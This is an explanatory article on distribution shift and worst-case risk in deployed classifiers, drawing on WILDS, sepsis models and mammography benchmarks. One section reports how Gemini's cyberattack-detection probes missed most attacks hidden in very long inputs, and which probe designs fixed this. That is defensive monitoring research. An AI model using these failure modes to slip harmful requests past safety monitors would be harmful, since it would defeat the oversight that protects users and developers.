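# Distribution shift and worst-case risk in deployed classifiers

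## What test accuracy promises and how data change after deployment

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case and predicts an unknown label. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants will repay, hospitals to predict which patients have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and email providers to filter spam. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning. They collect past cases whose true labels they know and run an algorithm that searches for a rule that matches those labels as often as possible. Then they test the rule on past cases that they kept out of the search. Test accuracy is the share of these held-out cases that the rule labels correctly.

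After deployment, a classifier receives data from different patients and equipment, and sometimes from people who have worked out how it makes decisions. A distribution shift is any difference between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use. Such shifts are common, and test accuracy alone cannot predict them.

### Scores, thresholds and risk

X stands for the inputs, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood results, and Y for the true label, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. A positive case is one that has the property in question, whether that is sepsis or a repaid loan. Most classifiers first compute a numerical score, meant to be higher for cases more likely to be positive. The ideal score is the probability P(Y=1 | X=x), which is the share of positives among all cases with inputs x. The classifier then flags every case that scores above a threshold.

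The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A loss function assigns a number to each combination of decision and true label, and a classifier's risk is its expected loss on a stated distribution of cases. The simplest choice is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the risk is the error rate. Under that loss, the best possible rule flags a case when its probability of being positive exceeds one half, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*.

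When false alarms and missed positives are not equally bad, the best threshold for flagging an example is no longer 50%. Suppose a false alarm has loss a and a missed positive has loss b. If an example is positive with probability r, flagging it has expected loss (1 − r)·a and not flagging it has expected loss r·b, so flagging has the lower expected loss whenever r is above a/(a + b). A hospital that considers a missed case of sepsis nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag every patient whose probability of sepsis is above 10%.

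### What a held-out test measures

An algorithm can memorize its training cases, so accuracy on those cases proves little. Held-out cases avoid this problem. Suppose that n held-out cases come independently from one probability distribution, and that future cases will come from the same one. The test error is then an average of n independent results, each with an expected value equal to the true error rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem on averages, the probability that the test error differs from the true error rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Under these assumptions, test accuracy on 10,000 held-out cases falls within 1.4 percentage points of true accuracy at least 95% of the time, for any classifier and any distribution.

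The argument depends on the training and deployment distributions being the same. The training distribution is the one the training cases came from, and the deployment distribution is the one the classifier meets in use. Held-out cases are normally a random slice of the same collection as the training cases, so they follow the training distribution. Adding more of them makes the estimate of risk on that distribution more precise, but it does not correct for any difference between the two distributions.

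*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from sick patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, including on held-out samples from the same collection. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption, and the sick and healthy people tested in practice would not have differed in this way.

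No general remedy exists, because some shifts do not change the inputs. The same chapter gives an example in which the correct labels for cats and dogs are swapped while the photographs stay the same. A classifier that was 95% accurate is now 5% accurate, and nobody could discover this from the photographs alone. Any statement about accuracy in use therefore requires an assumption about what has stayed the same.

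### Covariate, label and concept shift

The standard way to state such assumptions is to split the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y), into two factors. There are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The first line describes drawing a case's inputs and then its label given those inputs. The second describes drawing the label and then inputs typical of that label. Both are always true, but they make different parts of the distribution easy to hold fixed.

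Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. If P(Y | X) is unchanged, a 70-year-old with given readings is as likely to be ill as before, but there are more 70-year-olds. The ideal rule stays the same, but the learned rule only approximates it, and the approximation may be poor for ages that were scarce in the training data.

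Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. In winter more people have flu, but a person with flu has the same symptoms as in summer.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Americans in different regions use different words for soft drinks, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on location. Butler and colleagues note that when the clinical definition of sepsis changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, the set of patients labeled as having sepsis also changed.

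Label shift can be confused with concept shift because it also changes P(Y | X). For example, a cough is more likely to mean flu in flu season. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) distinguishes the two by also looking at P(X | Y), which stays fixed under label shift but changes under concept shift. Anyone who knows the new label frequencies can correct the old probabilities for label shift by arithmetic, but correcting for concept shift usually requires collecting new labels.

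The terminology was slow to settle. The name "dataset shift", a synonym for distribution shift, dates from Quiñonero-Candela's 2009 volume *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) listed six other names for the same idea and several incompatible definitions of covariate shift. Label shift is still also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift". The three types have lasted, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, uses them too.

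We often cannot tell from unlabelled data which type of shift has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no amount of such data can separate covariate shift from label shift. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's visitors have flu, that nine in ten of those cough, and that one in ten of the others do. Then 18% of visitors cough, and half of the coughers have flu. Some months later 26% of visitors cough, which either type of shift could explain equally well. If it is label shift, flu has spread to 20% of visitors. If it is covariate shift, perhaps because dusty air has brought in more coughers, half of them with flu as before, only about 14% of visitors have flu.

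A wrong guess about the type of shift leads to the wrong fix. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and apply the usual correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to the training cases that resemble the new hospital's patients. The correction barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors. The same patient produces different readings at each hospital, so the relation between readings and sepsis has changed. The right fix is to calibrate the monitors.

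Real shifts can also change both factors at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set these cases aside as rare and, for the time being, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues hold that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. The later view is more convincing for hospitals, since two hospitals can easily differ in their patients, scanners and referral rules at the same time. The pure types are best treated as working assumptions that must be justified in each case.

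### One classifier at two prevalences

Label shift is the easiest type to follow in numbers, and it shows how much depends on the choice of accuracy measure. Four measures recur throughout the field:

- Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags.
- Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is one minus specificity.
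- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes all thresholds at once. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

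Suppose we apply a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity to 1,000 people in each of two places. In the first place, 10% of the people have the disease, and in the second, 2% do.

| Among 1,000 people | 10% positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Negative cases flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| All flags | 170 | 114 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |
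| Accuracy | 89.0% | 89.8% |

A flag is right nearly half the time in the first setting but only one time in seven in the second, even though the classifier is the same. Sensitivity and specificity don't change because each is measured within only one group, sick or healthy, and label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each group the same. AUROC doesn't change either, since it depends only on how scores are distributed within each group. Flags are less reliable in the second setting because it has more healthy people for each sick person, and therefore more false alarms for each correct flag.

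Accuracy goes up slightly, but it is a poor measure of performance here because a rule that never flags anyone would be 90% accurate in the first setting and 98% accurate in the second.

Label shift also makes the scores wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive equal the population odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on P(X | Y), which label shift doesn't change. Where prevalence is 10%, someone correctly scored at 50% has odds of 1 to 1 against population odds of 1 to 9, so the factor is 9. Where prevalence is 2%, the population odds are 2 to 98, and the same person's probability is about 16%. A doctor there who treats everyone scored above 50% would treat people whose true probability is well below that. Recomputing the scores for the new prevalence corrects this, with the threshold still based on the harm of each kind of error.

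Standard evaluation tends to hide changes in data after deployment. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) reviewed papers from three machine-learning conferences and found mostly tests at one fixed threshold or on a fixed number of top-scoring cases, although both thresholds and prevalence vary after deployment.

### New domains and new proportions

Shifts can also be sorted by where the cases come from. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d, and the overall distribution is the weighted sum Σ q_d·P_d.

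In subpopulation shift, every domain seen in deployment also appeared in training, and only the proportions change. The overall error rate is the average of the error rates within the domains, weighted by their proportions, so it is simple to recalculate. One WILDS classifier, which identifies land use from satellite images, was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. If those were the only two regions, a user with nine American images for every African one would see 53% accuracy, and a user with equal numbers would see 44%. No mixture of the two regions could bring accuracy below 32.8%, which is an error rate of 67.2%. That error rate is the classifier's worst-case risk over these mixtures, meaning the highest risk it has on any distribution in a chosen collection. Label shift is the special case in which each domain contains the examples with one label.

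Error rates are harder to predict in a new domain. One WILDS task uses tissue slides from five hospitals. The classifier learns to find tumours in slides from some of the hospitals and is tested on slides from a different one. The new hospital had zero weight in training, so there is no error rate for it to reweight. Any forecast has to assume that the new hospital resembles the old ones in the respects that matter. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two settings can blur, for instance when a domain appeared in training but only in a handful of cases.

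### Shifts that the classifier causes

The discussion so far has assumed that the classifier does not affect the deployment distribution. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use "exogenous" for shifts that arise independently of the model, such as an ageing population, and "endogenous" for shifts that result from decisions based on the model. Endogenous shifts are also called model-induced shifts.

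Lending data can change for reasons unrelated to a bank's lending rule or in response to it. A recession raises defaults whatever rule the bank uses. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an example of the second kind, in which a bank finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending by footwear. Suppose the repayment rates were 90% and 70%, with equal numbers in each group. Once applicants learn of the rule and all wear Oxfords, the repayment rate among Oxford wearers falls to 80%, although no applicant has become more or less reliable, and the rule can no longer distinguish between applicants. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) gives a more realistic example, in which applicants change how they use credit cards to look creditworthy. The study of such responses is called strategic classification.

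The rule can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges high interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely. If the model predicted less risk, the loans would be cheaper, and some of the same people could repay them. The bank also observes repayment only on the loans it grants, so each rule determines which cases are available to train the next one.

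Ordinary risk has no place for any of this, because it takes the distribution as fixed before anyone chooses a classifier. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a map: D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. They then define performative risk as the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from D(θ)

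The parameters θ affect both the loss and the distribution, but a held-out test on past data measures only their effect on the loss. The bank's old records date from before the footwear rule, when people chose their shoes for other reasons.

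## Measuring how much accuracy a shift costs

Once a hospital has true labels for some of its own patients, it can compute a classifier's error rate on them. Working out how much of that error the shift caused is harder. This matters because training on the hospital's own cases should reduce error caused by the shift, but will change little if the hospital's patients are simply harder to classify.

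### The right comparison

Developers commonly measure the accuracy lost to a shift by training a classifier, then subtracting its accuracy on deployment cases from its accuracy on held-out cases from the training distribution. Koh and colleagues explain that this difference can be misleading because one set of test cases may be harder than the other for any classifier, whatever its training data. Their example is a classifier trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to tell apart. If the North American fields are denser, accuracy will be lower there even for a classifier trained on North American fields.

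A little notation separates the two effects. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Let f_P be the classifier trained on P, and f_Q a classifier trained in the same way on the same number of cases from Q. R_Q(f) is the risk of classifier f on Q. Then

R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P) = [R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_Q)] + [R_Q(f_Q) − R_P(f_P)]

The left side is the usual subtraction. The first bracket is the accuracy lost to the shift, because both classifiers in it are tested on the same deployment cases and differ only in their training data. The second bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two distributions, which can be positive or negative. The usual subtraction can therefore hide a real loss from the shift or show one that does not exist.

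Koh and colleagues trained a language model to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews from four product categories, including books and electronics. It was right on 75.4% of new reviews from those categories and on 75.2% of reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, a category it had not been trained on. The usual subtraction gives a loss of only 0.2 percentage points because clothing reviews were easier to rate. A model trained on clothing reviews was right on 83.0% of them, so the shift actually reduced accuracy by 7.8 points.

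One task used New York police records of about 500,000 stops of pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon. A classifier had to predict, from what an officer could observe before the stop, whether the pedestrian had one. At a threshold that found 60% of all the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged. More training data of the same kind would not have helped. A classifier trained only on stops of Black pedestrians did no better, at 13.1%, and Black and Hispanic pedestrians already made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues conclude that the records were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

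### When the right comparison is out of reach

Training f_Q requires as many labelled deployment cases as the original training set contained, and a developer with that many would usually have trained on them already. None of the ten WILDS datasets had enough, so Koh and colleagues used three main substitutes.

They preferred a "mixed-to-test" comparison, in which the developer replaces part of the training set with deployment cases, trains a second classifier on the mixture, and tests both classifiers on the remaining deployment cases. This keeps the test cases fixed, but it probably understates the accuracy lost to the shift, since the second classifier has to fit both distributions at once. The comparison also shows whether one classifier can handle both distributions. If none can, the problem may lie in the type of model or in the inputs, and a better training method is unlikely to solve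 it.

The usual subtraction, which Koh and colleagues call train-to-train, is acceptable when there are many domains and the test domains are chosen at random. The WILDS wildlife photographs come from 323 cameras. The researchers assigned these cameras to training or testing at random, so there was no reason to expect the test cameras' photographs to be harder to classify.

For subpopulation shift, the groups are often too small to train a separate classifier on each, so researchers instead compare average accuracy with accuracy on the worst-performing group.

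The estimated loss of accuracy from a shift can depend on the comparison used. One WILDS task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a sample of human cells received, using microscope images from new batches of experiments. A classifier with standard training was 29.9% accurate on the new batches and 35.9% accurate on new images from the old batches, which suggests a loss of 6 percentage points. A classifier trained partly on the new batches was 39.8% accurate on them, which suggests a loss of about 10 points. The usual comparison, with accuracy on the old batches, underestimated the loss because the new batches contained slightly more of the cell type that the classifier handled best.

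The table gives six of the WILDS results for standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss on the training data. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task and shift | Comparison | Reference | Under shift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Toxic online comments, worst group | Average against worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
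| Star ratings, reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average against low percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Wheat heads, new countries | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Genetic treatments, new batches | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Code completion, new repositories | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps measure different things. In the largest, for toxic comments, 92.2% is the accuracy over all comments, while 56.0% is the lowest accuracy on any one slice of them. Koh and colleagues defined the slices by which of eight identities a comment mentioned, such as Muslim, Black or female, and by whether it was toxic. The 56.0% is therefore the worst case if the proportions of these slices change, and a website with the usual mix of comments would still see about 92%. Training aimed at the worst slice raised the lowest accuracy to 70.0%.

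Worst-group figures can also be low by chance. Koh and colleagues tested a model on Yelp reviews by 1,600 reviewers it had not seen, with 25 reviews from each. It was right on 71.5% of reviews on average and on 56.0% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. With only 25 reviews each, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at 60.1% even if every reviewer had been equally easy. Only about 4 of the 15.5 points between the average and the 10th percentile reflect real differences between reviewers.

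### The tumour classifier

The tumour result is the best-known WILDS result, and several comparisons exist for the same data. The dataset has about 450,000 small image patches cut from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. Half of the patches contain tumour, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose training settings, and tested on the fifth.

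Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The 23-point gap between the training hospitals and the fifth may overstate the drop at a typical new hospital. The held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches, so 93.2% may be too high even for new patients at the three training hospitals. Koh and colleagues also chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most different from the others. Earlier work had found that the main source of variation between hospitals was staining, the dyeing of tissue to make cells visible.

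Koh and colleagues then moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and probably more, since one slide is very little data from which to learn a new hospital's staining. These results don't show how much of the remaining gap, from 82.9% to 93.2%, is also due to the shift.

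Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied between training runs. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier ten times with different random starting points, and the standard deviation was 6.4 points. Some runs did well at every hospital, but no test on the training hospitals or the fourth hospital could reliably identify them. Testing one trained classifier once is therefore weak evidence of how the same training method will do elsewhere.

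*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a rerun of the WILDS baseline with the same kind of network. Accuracy was 96.6% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and still fell to 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two.

### Shifts that cost little

Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS datasets because standard training did much worse on them under the shift than without it. The benchmark therefore shows that large drops in accuracy happen, but not how often. They also published results for datasets they considered and left out, which help correct for this selection.

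One dataset consisted of images from cars' cameras, and the task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians or traffic lights, each image contained. A classifier trained on images from New York was right 87.9% of the time on new images from New York and 86.9% on images from California. Another classifier, trained on a mixture of day and night images, did slightly better on a test with no daytime images (89.7%) than on the mixture (87.1%). Other researchers had found real losses on the same images when the task was to draw a box around each object. At night, it is presumably easier to recognize a car from its tail lights than to mark its outline.

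Shifts over time also reduced accuracy only slightly on reviews. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2013 and earlier was at most 1.1 points less accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on reviews from those later years. On Yelp, the largest gap was about 3 points.

They left out a genomics dataset for a different reason. The task was to predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in new cell types. Accuracy fell, but even a model trained on all the cell types could not fit them all, and results varied widely between runs, so it was impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the shift.

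These cases suggest that a visible change in the inputs is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, which also depends on the task. Testing one shift at a time can also miss a loss. In the WILDS land-use task, the classifier's accuracy differed between regions of the world only on images from later years than the training data.

### Large pretrained models

The WILDS baselines are small models by current standards. Many developers now start with a large pretrained model, which has learned general features from a very large dataset, and adapt it to their task. This pretraining might reduce the accuracy lost on data from new hospitals and cameras.

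In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained models on 15 sets of breast X-rays from 12 countries and regions. They used each model, unchanged, to turn every X-ray into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple classifier on the numbers from one source and applied it to the other sets. The three tasks were grading breast density, with training data from the United States; predicting the radiologist's rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with training data from Vietnam; and predicting cancer, with training data from Australia.

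For density and BI-RADS, AUROC was on average 0.092 lower on the other sets than on held-out data from the source. For cancer it was 0.017 higher. Nguyen and colleagues note that the datasets define cancer status differently, and that some come from routine screening while others contain an unusually high share of cancer cases, so the increase doesn't show that cancer is easier to detect abroad. Their comparison is train-to-train, so differences in difficulty affect the results for all three labels, but they are easier to see for cancer because AUROC rose when a drop was expected.

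Pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee a smaller loss. DINOv3, pretrained on ordinary photographs, reached an average AUROC of 0.635 for BI-RADS on the other sets. After further pretraining on a large American collection of mammograms, its BI-RADS score fell to 0.601 and its cancer score fell from 0.677 to 0.626, while its density score rose slightly. Models trained on mammograms together with text reports did best, but even the best of them reached only 0.688 for BI-RADS and 0.718 for cancer.

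Ranking the models on the source data was still useful. For BI-RADS, the models that did best on the source also tended to do best elsewhere, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. For cancer, the correlation was 0.61.

Results on wildlife photographs are similar. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions, on two WILDS tasks, the wildlife cameras and the satellite images. CLIP did poorly on both without further training and much better after training on the task. In *WildIng* (2026), a model designed to cope with new regions identified animals in photographs from an unfamiliar set of cameras with 50% accuracy on one test and 40% on another. These accuracies are low, but measuring how much accuracy was lost to the shift would require testing a similar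 model on the same photographs after training it on that region.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

These comparisons are much harder for a classifier in everyday use, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an outside test at a large academic hospital. In that test, the model had an AUROC of only 0.63, missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

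*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that other outside tests gave AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A shift between hospitals is only one possible reason Epic's own tests and outside ones disagree. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a poor choice of labels and inputs also contributed. For example, the model's first version included antibiotics as an input, and doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection.

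Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The test was prospective, meaning it used scores the model produced in live use. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For each health system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and measured its performance there.

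| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |

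The clearest finding is that the new version did better than the old one at every site. Wong and colleagues scored the same encounters with both versions, so differences between hospitals can't explain the improvement. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold, even when both use the same product. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to Tuttle and colleagues. At Michigan, the threshold had to be set at 14 to catch 60% of cases, so a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer.

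The differences between the four sites are harder to interpret. Some are due to prevalence. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity but a positive predictive value of only 0.20, because so few of its patients had sepsis. If its rate of sepsis had been the same as Oregon's, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, about half of its flags would have been right. But prevalence cannot explain the range of AUROCs, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC.

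Several other things differed between the sites:

- Each health system had tuned the model to its own past patients, so the four sites were not using quite the same classifier.
- The patients differed. Wong and colleagues think that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins outside the hospital, which was more common at Emory and MetroHealth. Michigan and Oregon also had sicker patients who stayed longer, and a patient with 93 scores has more chances to trigger a false alarm than a patient with 11.
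- The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour if they had no blood count yet, since the model gives no reliable score in that case. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.
- The labels depended on doctors' decisions. A patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and hospitals may differ in how readily their doctors do so.

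The model may have affected its own labels. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because doctors had already been receiving alerts from the old version and sepsis rates did not change after the new one arrived.

The range from 0.82 to 0.92 therefore describes how well the model did at each place, but not how much performance it loses when moved from one place to another. Measuring that loss at Michigan would require running the model tuned for Emory on Michigan's patients and comparing it with the model tuned for Michigan.

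Even for one version of the model in one hospital system, the AUROC depends on whether scores are evaluated per hospitalization or per hour. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. They first used one score per hospitalization. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. When they instead used each hour's score to predict whether sepsis would begin within the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to about 4%.

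Both figures describe the same model and the same patients, so none of the difference is due to a shift. The hourly method is closer to what a doctor experiences, because a doctor has to decide about each alert without knowing whether or when sepsis will begin. Anyone comparing figures from two hospitals should first check that both used the same method, since a change in method can look like a loss of accuracy.

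### Misuse classifiers and longer inputs

Google made a cleaner comparison for its Gemini language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each one. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as inputs. Because the language model has to compute them anyway, a probe adds very little computation compared with having a second language model check every request.

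Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short inputs and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on much longer inputs. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. The team set each probe's threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Probe | Missed, short inputs | Missed, long inputs | False alarms, long harmless inputs |
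|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the scores of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages them, so a few high scores make little difference to the average of a very long input. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this did not help much. Neither probe raised many false alarms on long harmless inputs, so a developer who looked only at false alarms would not have noticed a problem.

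The third row gives the comparison that Koh and colleagues recommend. The two attention probes have the same design and were tested on the same long inputs, but only one had long inputs in its training data. That probe missed 1.3% of the attacks and the other missed 87.9%, so the shift raised the miss rate by almost 87 percentage points. The long inputs were not harder in themselves, since the probe trained on them did better on long inputs than on short ones.

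Training on long inputs, however, cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, and the numbers for so many tokens do not all fit into the memory of Google's chips at once. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that would work on long inputs after training only on short ones. Using only the highest-scoring tokens nearly eliminated missed attacks but raised the false alarm rate to 7.8%, which is far too high when most traffic is harmless. Taking averages within windows of ten tokens and using the highest average was a better compromise. This probe missed 3.0% of attacks on long inputs and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless ones. The work informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini.

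Training on a type of input did not always make the classifier accurate on it. The training data included conversations in which a harmful purpose becomes clear only after several turns, yet the attention probe missed 35.9% of such attacks in testing, compared with 10.0% of attacks in short inputs. The conversations contain enough information to do better, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 13.5% when asked to classify them directly.

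## Defining worst-case risk by choosing which shifts to guard against

Kramár and colleagues knew that their probes would receive very long inputs, so they could collect some and measure the miss rate. Developers often don't know which shift is coming. They can still decide which deployment distributions seem possible and work out how badly the classifier would do on the worst of them. The collection of distributions is the uncertainty set, U, and the result is the worst-case risk of the classifier f:

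R_U(f) = sup R_Q(f), over all Q in U

R_Q(f) is the risk on distribution Q, as before. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that none of these risks exceeds. It is the maximum risk whenever some distribution in the set has a risk equal to it.

A worst-case error can be interpreted only if we know which distributions U contains. Suppose classifier A looks for fractures in X-rays, 95% of which come from fixed machines and 5% from portable ones. It errs on 3% of the fixed-machine X-rays and 40% of the portable ones, so its average error is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.85%. If U contains only the training distribution, the worst-case error is also 4.85%. If U contains every possible distribution, the worst-case error is 100% for A and for any other classifier that ever makes a mistake, because U then includes a distribution made up entirely of cases the classifier gets wrong.

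### The maximum over environments

Machine-learning researchers often describe the set as a collection of environments, meaning the places, times or instruments that data come from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) risk as

R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), over all e in E_all

where R^e(f) is the risk in environment e. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) writes the same quantity with a supremum, which also covers collections with no single worst environment. For Arjovsky and colleagues, E_all contains every possible experimental condition, including hypothetical ones. Their example of a hypothetical environment is one in which somebody switches off the Sun.

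Their numerical example shows how much depends on this choice. The task is to predict a number Y from two others, X₁ and X₂. X₁ helps to cause Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

- X₁ is random, with mean 0 and variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus random noise of variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus random noise of variance 1.

The training data come from two environments, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. X₂ predicts Y well in both, since it differs from Y only by a little noise. The best linear rule for the second environment is X₁/21 + 20·X₂/21. Its mean squared error is 0.93 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A rule that ignores X₂ and predicts that Y equals X₁ has errors of 10 and 20. The rule that uses X₂ therefore has a much lower worst-case risk over the two observed environments, 0.95 against 20.

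E_all also contains environments in which something other than Y determines X₂. If X₂ is always a million, the rule that uses X₂ predicts about 952,000 for a Y that is usually within a few units of zero. Because X₂ can be arbitrarily large, this rule's worst-case risk is infinite. The rule that ignores X₂ errs only by the noise in Y, which Arjovsky and colleagues assume has bounded variance. It is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk over E_all.

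The better rule depends on whether the relation between X₂ and Y could change. If X₂ is a reliable instrument that will stay in place, ignoring it makes the squared error at least ten times larger for no benefit. The training data cannot show whether the relation will hold. As *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out, nobody can verify without further assumptions that a relation holds in all environments, because nobody has data from all of them.

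### Groups and subpopulations

The simplest practical set consists of all mixtures of groups that the developer already knows. If P_g is the distribution of cases in group g, the set is

U = { Σ β_g·P_g : every β_g ≥ 0 and Σ β_g = 1 }

As with the satellite images from two regions, the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Classifier A's worst-case error is therefore 40%, its error on the minority group, which would occur at a clinic with only portable machines.

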